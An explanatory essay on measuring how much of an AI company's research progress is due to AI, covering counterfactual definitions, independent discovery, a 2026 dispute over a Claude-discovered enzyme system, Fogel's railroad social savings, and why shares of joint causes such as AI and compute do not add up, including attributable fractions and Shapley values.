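If only one laboratory lost AI, it could still read its competitors' papers, hire their staff and copy what works, while they kept making discoveries with AI. If every laboratory lost AI at once, there would be less to copy, and each would slow down more than a laboratory that lost it alone. The first case is relevant to a company deciding whether to stop using AI on its own, and the second to a government considering a rule for the whole industry.

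Philosophers have tried to say in general which alternative a counterfactual refers to. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. He later argued that the most similar world usually shares our history until shortly before A, departs from it through a small local change, and then follows the ordinary laws of nature. This favours imagining a sudden withdrawal of AI, since that leaves the past unchanged.

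In the interventionist account, which Judea Pearl and James Woodward developed, a counterfactual describes what would happen if someone outside the system set one variable to a new value, cutting it off from its usual causes but leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Suppose a company gives up its AI tools because it has run out of money. The lack of money would also slow its progress, so the slowdown wouldn't measure the effect of the tools alone. An intervention would take away the tools without also taking away the money. Experiments that withhold AI from some researchers do this on a small scale.

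If AI's share of research progress is measured by what would have happened without AI, the estimate has to include the consequences of removing it. The company would have had time to hire more people if AI had been removed five years ago, but not if it were removed tomorrow morning. Anyone giving a percentage therefore needs to state when AI is removed as well as what is removed.

### Found a month early, or never found

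The rate without AI also depends on whether anyone else would have made AI's discoveries, and when. Suppose AI finds a training method on 1 January that adds half a point to a company's progress every month. If the company's researchers would have found it on 1 February, AI's contribution is half a point, however long the company uses the method. If nobody would ever have found it, AI's contribution is 6 points by the end of the year and 12 by the end of the next. Measured by share of the work, AI's contribution would be the same in both cases.

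Sociologists have long studied how replaceable discoverers are by looking at *multiple discoveries*, which several scientists make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Merton (1963) observes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science contains thousands of such cases. They suggest that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger claim from his earlier work, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person appears to have made. It gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

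Taken literally, this would leave very little credit for anyone, human or machine. But Merton added that a solution may be far from inevitable if only a few people are working on the problem. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton also argued that a scientific genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries.

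Asking what would have happened without AI seems a good way to think about its contribution. If an AI system finds in a week what twenty researchers would have found over two years, the results would have been found anyway, but the system has still saved nearly two years.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy collects evidence on how often someone else makes the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but Clancy estimates that the chance for any one project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found a similar rate of 2.9%. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

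Important ideas attract more people, which makes rediscovery more likely. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, the probability that nobody finds the idea within twenty years falls to 12%. With a constant annual chance p, the average wait is 1/p years, which is 40 years at 2.5% and 10 years at 10%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific knowledge is fairly secure but its branches and twigs are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody could see in advance, because few people are looking for them.

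These rates don't carry over directly to AI research. Several large laboratories work on much the same problems, so the annual chance that a competitor finds a valuable training method may be well above 10%. At 50%, the average wait is only two years. But laboratories keep many methods secret, and a company that can't learn about a competitor's discovery still saves time by making the same discovery itself.

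Getting results early is also different from moving faster. If a company's pace is otherwise steady and AI brings every result forward by one month, the company stays a month ahead but progresses at the same rate as before. For a lasting speed-up, the lead has to keep growing. A company that moves s times as fast does in t months what would otherwise take st months, so its lead is (s − 1)t months. At 1.5 times the speed, the lead is six months after one year and twelve months after two.

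### The enzyme that a Copenhagen group had already studied

A September 2026 dispute in biology, rather than AI R&D, shows how hard it is to establish even one of these dates. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes.

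*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some very large viruses that infect bacteria, AI agents found the gene for such an enzyme together with a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units. Anthropic named the system ART, but nobody yet knows what it does.

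According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. An expert would have needed weeks or months to do the same work. This comparison gives one estimate of the time Claude saved, but it assumes an expert would have started the search on the same day.

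Mario Rodriguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, gave a very different account. He said he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had shared its research with the model and that the new finding matched their work.

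Mestre worries that Anthropic used his material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

If Anthropic's account is right, this is a multiple discovery. Claude's contribution to public knowledge is then the time between Anthropic's preprint and the date the Copenhagen group would have published, which could be a few months or several years. Other biologists couldn't use the four years of earlier work because they hadn't seen the results, so that work doesn't reduce Claude's contribution to zero. Merton similarly says that redundant discoveries are not necessarily superfluous. A second discovery can confirm the first and make other scientists more likely to notice it.

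If Mestre's suspicion is right, the agents' success depended partly on his work. Claude might not have found the system without the Copenhagen group, which might still have published it without Claude. The problem is then how to divide credit between causes that were both present.

Mestre had worked with Anthropic's models constantly for three years. Without Claude, his own research might have gone more slowly, so its actual progress doesn't show when he would have finished without AI. The discovery might therefore have come later if Claude had never existed than if Anthropic had simply not run the 950 agents in its biology project, because in the second case he would still have had Claude's help.

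It is also unclear how much was left to discover. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described one such enzyme in a large virus and a stretch of non-coding DNA next to it. Anthropic added to this by recognising the repeats, linking them to the partner gene and proposing that the three parts form a family of systems. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. It therefore seems that others could have made at least part of the discovery, though we can't tell from this when they would have done so.

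### Building the canals

The economic historian Robert Fogel made one of the most thorough attempts to work out what the world would have been like without a particular technology. Historians had regarded railroads as indispensable to American economic growth in the nineteenth century. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if railroads had never existed.

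He measured the difference with what he called the *social saving*. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines this as the extra amount that society would have to pay to do what it did after an innovation, but without it. If the cost per unit is c₀ without the innovation and c₁ with it, and people use Q units after the innovation, then

social saving = (c₀ − c₁)Q.

For example, if a million people pay $8 for something that would have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million.

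The economic historian Lance Davis describes the calculation in a review of the book. To estimate the saving on long-distance shipments, Fogel took wheat, corn, beef and pork, which made up 42% of agricultural income. He worked out how much of each had to travel from ten markets in the Midwest to almost 200 areas in the East and South. From 825 possible routes between pairs of cities he took a sample of 30, and compared the cheapest way to ship the goods with and without railroads. The version without them also had to include damaged cargoes, extra wagon journeys, slower travel and the months when canals froze. (Fogel proposed finding the cheapest routes with a mathematical procedure called linear programming, but he never actually solved the problem and used the routes that he assumed it would give.)

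The social saving on these shipments came to 0.6% of gross national product. For shorter shipments within regions, one of Fogel's methods gave 2.8%, assuming that Americans would have kept using only the waterways and roads they had. When he allowed for additional canals and better roads, the figure fell to 1.2%. The economist Paul David later calculated that extending the canals this way would have returned more than 50% a year on the investment, so people would have had a strong reason to dig them.

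The Minneapolis Fed puts Fogel's overall figure for the railroads' contribution at no more than 5% of the economy in 1890, even though railroads had taken over most of the freight. The article *Railroads in American Economic Growth* calls their victory over canals and rivers "beyond dispute" and describes how one waterway after another fell out of use. As in Jones's model, a technology can take over most of the work and still save only a little if the next-best method is nearly as good.

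Fogel also expressed the result as a delay. Without railroads, Americans would have reached their 1 January 1890 income per person by 31 March of that year. The length of the delay depends on how fast income grows as well as on how much railroads saved. If income per person grows by 2% a year, a loss of 0.5% takes about three months to make up, but a loss of 5% takes about two and a half years. The three-month delay is therefore more consistent with the smaller of Fogel's figures. For AI, too, the same difference in the level of a capability means a longer delay when progress is slower.

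An AI company could use Fogel's method on its own research. It could take a sample of last quarter's projects, list what AI did in each, and estimate the cost of getting the same work from extra engineers or older software. It would then add the cost of finishing later and subtract what it would have gained from preparing for a world without AI. The result would depend on many assumptions, but critics could change any of them and recalculate the figure.

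The calculation overstates the saving because it assumes that people would have bought the same quantity at the old price. Economists usually prefer a measure that gives less credit for purchases people make only because the price has fallen. Leunig finds that if halving a price doubles the quantity bought, this measure is 69% of the social saving when the price halves and only 26% when it falls to a tenth. The social saving on AI-written code would also be too large, because much of the code was worth writing only at the lower cost.

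Leunig also compares the social saving with growth accounting, which adds up a technology's contribution as if the resources it uses would otherwise have been idle, and so always gives a larger figure. The chips that run Claude for Anthropic's researchers could have run experiments instead, so a fair estimate should subtract the value of those experiments.

A more serious objection to Fogel is that an economy without railroads would have developed differently. Factories might have stayed small and served local customers, and some cities would have grown up elsewhere. Fogel kept the origins and destinations of the shipments fixed. Davis considers this cautious, because people would have adapted in ways that reduced the loss. But if cheap transport allowed manufacturers to expand and become more productive, a calculation based on the cost of shipping crops misses part of the benefit.

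ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, summarises a December 2019 working paper that tried to include railroads' effects on manufacturing. The paper found that doubling a county's access to railroads raised manufacturing productivity by 43.2% from 1860 to 1880. It estimated that GDP would have been 24.8% lower in 1890 without railroads, about five times the upper limit of Fogel's estimate. Much of the gap comes from allowing manufacturing to respond. Economists' estimates for railroads in 1890 still differ by a factor of five, so a precise figure for AI's share of a company's research last year deserves some suspicion.

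### When history could have gone differently

Fogel described one economy without railroads, but many were possible, depending on which canals people dug first and which towns grew around them. This is *path dependence*, where later outcomes depend on the order and accidents of earlier events. A simple model called the Pólya urn shows how strong the effect can be.

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of two blues is the same. That leaves a 1/3 chance of one of each, so zero, one and two reds are equally likely.

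This pattern continues. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two gives

probability of k reds = 1/(n + 1).

After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely. As the draws go on, the share of red balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, the average final share of red is 2/3, while a single draw after a hundred others changes the share by less than one percentage point.

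The two colours had exactly the same chance at the start, so a final urn with 90% red balls doesn't show that red had any advantage. Repeating the process could easily give 20% red.

In a 1989 paper, the economist Brian Arthur applied this reasoning to competing technologies. People arrive in a random order and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. If one gets far enough ahead by chance, even people who would otherwise prefer the other will choose it. One technology eventually takes the whole market in his model, whereas the share in the basic urn can settle anywhere, and the winner isn't necessarily the better technology. Paul David's 1985 paper on the QWERTY keyboard became the standard example. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it.

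Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for the superiority of the rival Dvorak layout was poor, and that its inventor may have been involved in some of the favourable tests. More generally, they argued that when an alternative is much better, someone can usually profit from helping people switch. History may still matter, but a claim that the wrong choice caused a large and lasting loss needs more evidence than the fact that one technology won.

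The computer scientist Sara Hooker describes a similar process within AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. The main algorithms for training neural networks existed for decades before the networks became dominant. The networks succeeded after researchers began to run them on graphics chips, which were made for video games but happened to be good at the necessary arithmetic. Companies then designed new chips for neural networks, which made it harder for other approaches to compete.

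AI tools could influence which research projects a company chooses. They help most when a project involves a lot of code and has results that are easy to check, so a company that uses them heavily has a reason to prefer such projects. Without AI, its researchers might have chosen different projects, rather than doing the same ones more slowly. It is very hard to know whether those other projects would have led to better models.

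Some evidence suggests that separate groups of scientists drift apart in their research. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of papers from the two sides became less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed results that remained unknown in the United States for decades. When the mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, the divergence doesn't seem to have greatly affected the overall quality of mathematics, which fits the view that the most important ideas often have more than one discoverer.

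Research progress is path dependent, so even a precisely described world without AI has a range of possible rates. Suppose a company progresses at 20 points a year with AI tools, and without them could equally well have progressed at 8, 12 or 16, depending on which ideas its researchers tried first. AI's share of the progress would then be 60%, 40% or 20%, with an expected value of 40%. Better measurements of the actual company would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about events that never happened.

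### Credit for later effects

AI's contribution also depends on how long we follow its consequences. If one advance speeds up the work on the next, its effects grow with time.

Suppose a company would make 10 points of progress every year without a certain advance. In the first year, AI makes the advance and progress rises by 10%, to 11 points. This leads to better methods and models, which raise the second year's progress by another 10%, to 12.1 points, and so on. After five years, the company has made about 67 points of progress instead of 50. If nobody else would ever have made the first advance, all the later gains depend on it, and 26% of the total would be missing without it.

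Now suppose people would have made the same advance one year later. They would then have set off the same chain of improvements, each a year late. The table gives the share of total progress that would be missing in each case.

| Years since the advance | If nobody else would have made it | If people would have made it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 9% |
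| 10 | 43% | 9% |

The two cases are identical in the first year, so no measurement taken then could distinguish them. After ten years, the irreplaceable advance accounts for almost five times as large a share of the total as the replaceable one. The replaceable advance's effect also grows in points, from 1 after the first year to about 16 after ten, because a one-year lead adds more points when progress is faster, but its share of the total stays the same.

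The calculation credits the first advance with everything that depends on it, even though each later step also needed researchers and chips. It also assumes that progress makes further progress easier, whereas in Cotra's model ideas get harder to find. If AI only reaches the easy ideas sooner, other researchers may catch up once AI runs out of them, and the lead in points could shrink instead of growing.

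The time horizon also matters when choosing a counterfactual. If a company loses its AI tools tomorrow, it keeps every method they have already helped to find, so the drop in its pace reflects only what the tools are adding now. If the tools had never existed, the company might also lack those methods and the advances that built on them. A company that has used AI for ten years could therefore slow down only a little in the first month after losing it, even if it would never have made so much progress without AI.

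## Why the shares of joint causes do not add up

Agreeing on what "without AI" means, including which tools disappear, when, and for how long, settles how much progress a company would lose without AI. But the company could also ask how much it would lose without its chips and count some of the same progress again, so the loss without AI doesn't settle how much of the credit belongs to AI.

A hypothetical company used to make progress at a rate of 1. It then adopted AI tools and bought extra computing power, and its rate is now 2.4. In this example, we also know what the rate would be with either change alone.

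| | Without extra compute | With extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI tools | 1 | 1.5 |
| With AI tools | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The total gain is 1.4. AI tools alone would have added 0.2 and compute alone 0.5, so the remaining 0.7 appears only when the company has both. These causes are *complementary*, meaning that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers with AI tools can prepare more experiments than the old chips can run, and new chips may sit idle if nobody has time to write experiments for them.

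AI's share of the gain depends on how much of the 0.7 we credit to AI. If we add AI first, progress rises from 1 to 1.2, and AI's share is 0.2/1.4, or 14%. If we add it last, progress rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and its share is 0.9/1.4, or 64%. The company ends up with the same tools, chips and rate of progress either way.

We could also start from the company as it is now and remove each cause separately. Without AI it would lose 0.9, or 64% of the gain. Without the extra compute it would lose 1.2, or 86%. Both shares are correct, but they total 150% because the 0.7 disappears whichever cause we remove, so it counts towards both.

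AI's share of the acceleration, as defined at the start, is (R − N)/(R − E), which comes to 64% when N, the rate without AI, is 1.5. The same definition gives compute a share of 86%. Together they total 150%, since shares defined this way don't have to add up to 100%.

### When causes add

Some causes do have separate shares. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, asks which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. If both discharge the same chemical, we can compare how much each one discharges. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, gives the example of two men who build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, it makes no sense to decide who did more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the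 wall.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), distinguished between asking whether a cause made a difference and asking how much it contributed. These questions can have different answers. If two people each push a stalled car with 300 newtons of force, and 250 would be enough to move it, each contributes half the force, but either could have moved the car alone. A man who mixes the mortar for a wall does make a difference, because there would be no wall without him, but no particular part of the wall is his.

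AI and compute in the invented company are like the mortar and the bricks. AI makes a difference of 0.9 with the extra compute and 0.2 without it, but there is no further fact about how much of the 2.4 came from AI.

Scientists have often tried to get around this problem by studying the differences between cases. The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Analysis of variance divides the variance into a part for each cause and a part for their interaction, and these parts do total 100%. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, which researchers had substituted for the original almost without noticing.

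Suppose many laboratories make progress according to the table above. If half have AI tools and an independently chosen half have extra compute, AI accounts for 26% of the variance in their progress, compute for 63% and the interaction for 11%. If 90% have extra compute instead, AI's share rises to 69% and compute's falls to 26%, although the effects in the table have not changed. If every laboratory had AI tools, AI's share would be zero.

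Removing a source of variance can even increase the total variance. If half the laboratories have AI tools but only one in ten has extra compute, the variance in progress is about 0.09. If all of them get extra compute, they no longer differ in compute, but the variance rises to about 0.20 because AI tools now make a bigger difference. Lewontin concludes that the analysis shows what causes do only when their effects add, meaning here that AI would raise progress by the same amount in every laboratory. Even then, the percentages depend on how many laboratories have each cause. Northcott extends this critique and also considers the technique ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

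A 2015 paper on cancer by Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein shows how easily people confuse the two questions. They found a correlation of 0.81 between the number of stem cell divisions in a tissue and its lifetime risk of cancer. Squaring this gives about 65%, and they concluded that only a third of the variation in risk among tissues was due to the environment or inherited genes. This finding became famous as the claim that two thirds of cancer is bad luck.

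*Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) quotes a reply in which Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin imagine exposing a whole population to a chemical that doubles the rate of every cancer. The chemical would then account for half of all cases, but the correlation across tissues would stay the same because the risk would have doubled in every tissue. Similarly, if AI tools had doubled the pace of every AI laboratory, comparing laboratories would not show the speedup.

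### Diseases with more than 100% of a cause

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades because they want to know how much disease is due to smoking, diet or pollution. Their usual measure is the *attributable fraction*, the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. If the exposure multiplies a person's risk by RR, the attributable fraction among exposed people is

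(RR − 1)/RR = 1 − 1/RR.

This is the formula for AI's share of progress, with the relative risk in place of the speed-up factor.

Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most foods that contain protein. It can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people who have both the genetic defect and a diet with enough phenylalanine. Changing either one prevents the disability, so the attributable fraction is 100% for the gene and 100% for the diet. Krieger traces this point to a 1968 analysis by Brian MacMahon.

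These percentages also depend on the population. Greenland and Robins (1988) point out in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that the gene's fraction approaches zero where everyone eats little phenylalanine. The gene is the same, but it causes harm only when the diet contains enough phenylalanine. AI's share of a company's progress could similarly fall because of a chip shortage, even if the AI had not changed.

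People often expect such shares to total 100% anyway. In 1981, Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. Their best estimates, which included 30% for tobacco and 35% for diet, happened to total 97%, and scientists and journalists treated them as parts of a whole. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more", because one cancer can have several causes.

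When several causes contribute, their shares can add up to more than 100%, but Krieger overstates this by saying they must. The shares of the two polluting factories add up to exactly 100%. The total can also be lower. If either AI or compute alone would have taken the invented company to 2.4, removing just one would change nothing, so both shares would be zero.

A surplus can also come from a mistake in the calculation. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. It calculates fractions of 17% and 38%, which total 54% before rounding, although the two exposures together cause only 44% of cases. The total is too high because each fraction's denominator omits the cases caused by the other exposure. Dividing by all the cases gives 11% and 33%, which add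 up to the correct 44% because nobody has both exposures. A total above 100% is therefore legitimate only if the causes work together.

Greenland and Robins also distinguish cases that would not have occurred by a certain date without the exposure from cases in which the exposure played any part. Suppose that 24 soldiers develop leukaemia within twenty years of a nuclear test, and that 18 would have done so without the radiation. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 soldiers, including the 18 who would have become ill within the twenty years anyway. In both scenarios, 25% of the cases would not have occurred within twenty years without the radiation, but the radiation played a part in 25% of cases in the first scenario and 100% in the second. A larger study would not show which scenario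 is right, because the number of cases is the same in both.

If a company makes 24 improvements in a year and would have made 18 without AI, it would have made a quarter fewer. AI might have helped with six of the improvements or with all 24. So "AI contributed to every improvement this year" can be true even if AI's share of progress is fairly small.

When compensation is owed, someone has to divide the part of the loss that two causes produced together. A person who gets lung cancer after exposure to both asbestos and tobacco smoke might be entitled to compensation from two parties. If each pays its own attributable fraction of the loss, the total can be more than the loss. Greenland and Robins suggest separating out the cases that needed both exposures and having one party pay a proportion of the compensation for them, while the other pays the rest.

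In the invented company, the joint part is 0.7, or half of the gain. The same method gives

AI's share = 14% + P × 50%.

Setting P to 0 treats AI as if it came first and gives 14%, while setting it to 1 treats AI as if it came last and gives 64%. Greenland and Robins regard the choice of P as a legal problem rather than a scientific one. They noted that courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay the full compensation.

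### Averaging over the orders

An obvious compromise is to set P to one half. AI then gets its own 0.2 plus half of the joint 0.7, which makes 0.55, or 39% of the gain. Compute gets 0.85, or 61%. This is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players. It gives each cause its average contribution over all the orders in which we could add them. AI contributes 0.2 when added first and 0.9 when added last, for an average of 0.55.

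For n causes, let v(S) be the gain from having only the causes in the set S. The Shapley value of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The second bracket is what i adds to the causes already there. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly those causes come before i. With two causes, both weights are one half.

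Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The amounts for all the causes add up to the total gain.
- Two causes that make the same difference in every combination get the same amount.
- A cause that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If we add two gains together, such as those from two separate projects, each cause gets the sum of what it would get from each.

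Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, says that the condition giving no credit to causes that make no difference can be derived from the other three. This is wrong. Dividing the gain equally among all the causes satisfies those three conditions, but if there were two causes and one did nothing, it would still get half the credit.

Epidemiologists use the same average. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* describes a method by Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller that removes risk factors one at a time, calculates how much disease each removal prevents, and averages the results over every possible order. With ten risk factors, there are more than 3.6 million orders. If a government plans to tackle the factors in a particular order, *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests using the figures for that order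 instead of the average.

The Shapley value still depends on the choice of scale. If we measure the company's progress in logarithms, AI's share is 21% when it comes first and 54% when it comes last, and its Shapley share is 37% instead of 39%. The choice of scale can also determine whether causes are complementary. Suppose the rate with both had been 1.8, which is 1.2 × 1.5. In logarithms, the effects would simply add, and AI's share would be 31% in either order. In the original units, their combined effect would still be slightly larger than the sum of their separate effects.

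### Credit for the past and decisions about the future

Sempere argues that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their *counterfactual impact*, the difference between the world with them and the world without them. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P produces 15 units of benefit if both donate to it and nothing if only one does. Each could instead fund a separate project that produces 10 units.

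If both choose P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project would fail if either one left. That is more than the 10 each would have with a separate project, so they may both choose P and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Each one's Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for a separate project, so if they compared Shapley values instead, they would choose the separate projects.

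Counterfactual impact can also be too small to be useful. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though they did invent it. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people release copies of a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, none of them made a difference given what the other nine did, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody was responsible.

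Critics replied that using the Shapley value can lead to bad decisions when other people's choices are already fixed. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can create 15 units by joining him or 10 by funding her own project. She should join him, but comparing her Shapley share of 7.5 with 10 would favor her own project.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar objection to dividing up credit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could let a fifth person take your place and save ten other people on your own. The miners are saved either way, but the ten die unless you go to them, so you do more good by going. Dividing up the credit makes staying look better, because your share of the miners is 25 lives if the credit is split four ways and 20 if it is split five ways.

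Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that Bob's payment is now a fixed part of Alice's situation. Only her decision is left, so the Shapley value is the same as her counterfactual impact, and she joins him. This answer seems right, but it means the Shapley value adds nothing to her decision. The Shapley value is more useful when people decide together or deal with each other repeatedly. If Alice always waits for Bob to pay and then claims all the credit, he may stop paying first.

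An AI company is often in Alice's position, since it has already bought its chips when it decides whether to renew its AI tools. Suppose the invented company could spend the same money on something else that would add 0.7 to its rate of progress. Dropping the AI tools would lower that rate by 0.9, so it should keep them. If it instead compared the 0.7 with AI's Shapley value of 0.55, it would drop the tools and make slower progress.

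The Shapley value also doesn't describe what would happen in any particular world. Subtracting 0.55 from the present rate leaves 1.85, but the company doesn't progress at that rate in any of the four situations in the table. Without AI, it would progress at 1.5.

### What counts as one cause

The Shapley value depends on how we divide up the causes. Suppose we split extra compute into chips and electricity, each useless without the other. AI is now one of three causes. It adds 0.9 in the third of the orders where it comes last and 0.2 in the rest, so its average falls to 0.43, or 31% of the gain. If we instead keep compute as one cause and split AI into two parts that are useless without each other, such as a model and the software that lets it run code, the two parts' combined share is 48%.

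| List of causes | AI's total Shapley share |
|---|---|
| AI, chips, electricity | 31% |
| AI, compute | 39% |
| Model, software, compute | 48% |

Splitting compute into more and more necessary parts would lower AI's share towards 14%, and splitting AI in the same way would raise it towards 64%. Whoever lists the causes can therefore get almost any result between these two figures, even though averaging was meant to avoid having to choose between them. How the causes are listed doesn't change the company's actual progress or the loss from removing AI as a whole.

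Sempere found a similar effect. He imagines a government that vaccinates 30% of a state's 10 million people and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one agent, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The charity still costs less per vaccination than the agencies do, but its share of the credit falls by more than four fifths.

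One solution, proposed by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1977, is to divide the credit between groups of causes first and then within each group. With chips and electricity in one group, AI would keep its 39%. But somebody still has to decide which causes belong together, and for a research company it isn't obvious whether staff who build AI tools should be grouped with AI or with the other researchers.

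### Which calculation a percentage needs

The table shows how the same invented company can produce very different percentages for AI.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the gain would AI have produced without the extra compute? | 0.2/1.4 | 14% |
| How much of the gain would disappear without AI? | 0.9/1.4 | 64% |
| How much of present progress would disappear without AI? | 0.9/2.4 | 38% |
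| What is AI's average contribution to the gain over both orders? | 0.55/1.4 | 39% |
| How much of the variance among laboratories is due to AI, if half have AI and half have extra compute? | 0.076/0.287 | 26% |

The 38% and the 39% are close only by coincidence. If neither AI nor compute had added anything alone, but the rate with both were still 2.4, AI's share of present progress would be 58% and its Shapley share of the gain would be 50%.

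Anyone deciding whether to withdraw or restrict AI needs to know what would be lost without it. A forecaster studying the feedback loop needs to compare current models with slightly better ones, given the compute the company will actually have. The Shapley value suits dividing a bonus or charting a year's progress in parts that must total 100%, but I would not use it to predict what happens when AI improves or disappears.

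Anthropic's safety threshold concerns a doubling of progress that is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. The invented company has more than doubled its rate of progress, and it needed both AI and the extra compute to do so. Lewontin warned against confusing the choice between alternative causes with the analysis of causes that work together, and "rather than" fits only alternative causes. A threshold based on whether progress would still have doubled without AI could avoid this problem.

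Subtracting a published percentage from 100% also does not give the contribution of everything else. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes this mistake in research on breast cancer, where reports that the major known risk factors account for about 25% of the disease led people to say that the other 75% had no known cause, even though known and unknown causes may work together in the same cases. In the invented company, 64% of the acceleration would disappear without AI. The remaining 36% is what the extra compute would have achieved alone, but compute's own share, by the same method, is 86%.

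## Separating AI from computing power, money and staff

The example of the invented company included figures for what AI tools and extra compute would each have achieved alone. Nobody can observe those figures for a real company, because its staff, chips, spending and use of AI all grew at once. Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain why countries become richer. Their standard method, *growth accounting*, is to subtract the growth of the inputs from the growth of output and examine what remains.

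### What remains after counting the inputs

Suppose a country's output Y depends on its capital K (machines, buildings and so on), its labour L, and a factor A for how productively it uses them. If g is a growth rate and α is capital's share of income, then

g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1 − α)·g_L.

The weights are shares of income because, in a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. If output grows by 4% a year, capital by 5% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%, the inputs account for 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 points of growth. The other 1.8 points are the *residual*. It is calculated by subtraction, not observed, so it contains new technology and better management along with every error in the other terms.

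In 1957, the economist Robert Solow used this method to study the United States between 1909 and 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. Growth in capital explained about one eighth of the increase, and the residual made up the rest. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, had found much the same over a longer period. Output per head had roughly quadrupled while labour and capital per head had risen by only 14%, so productivity must have risen by about 250%. He called this "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth".

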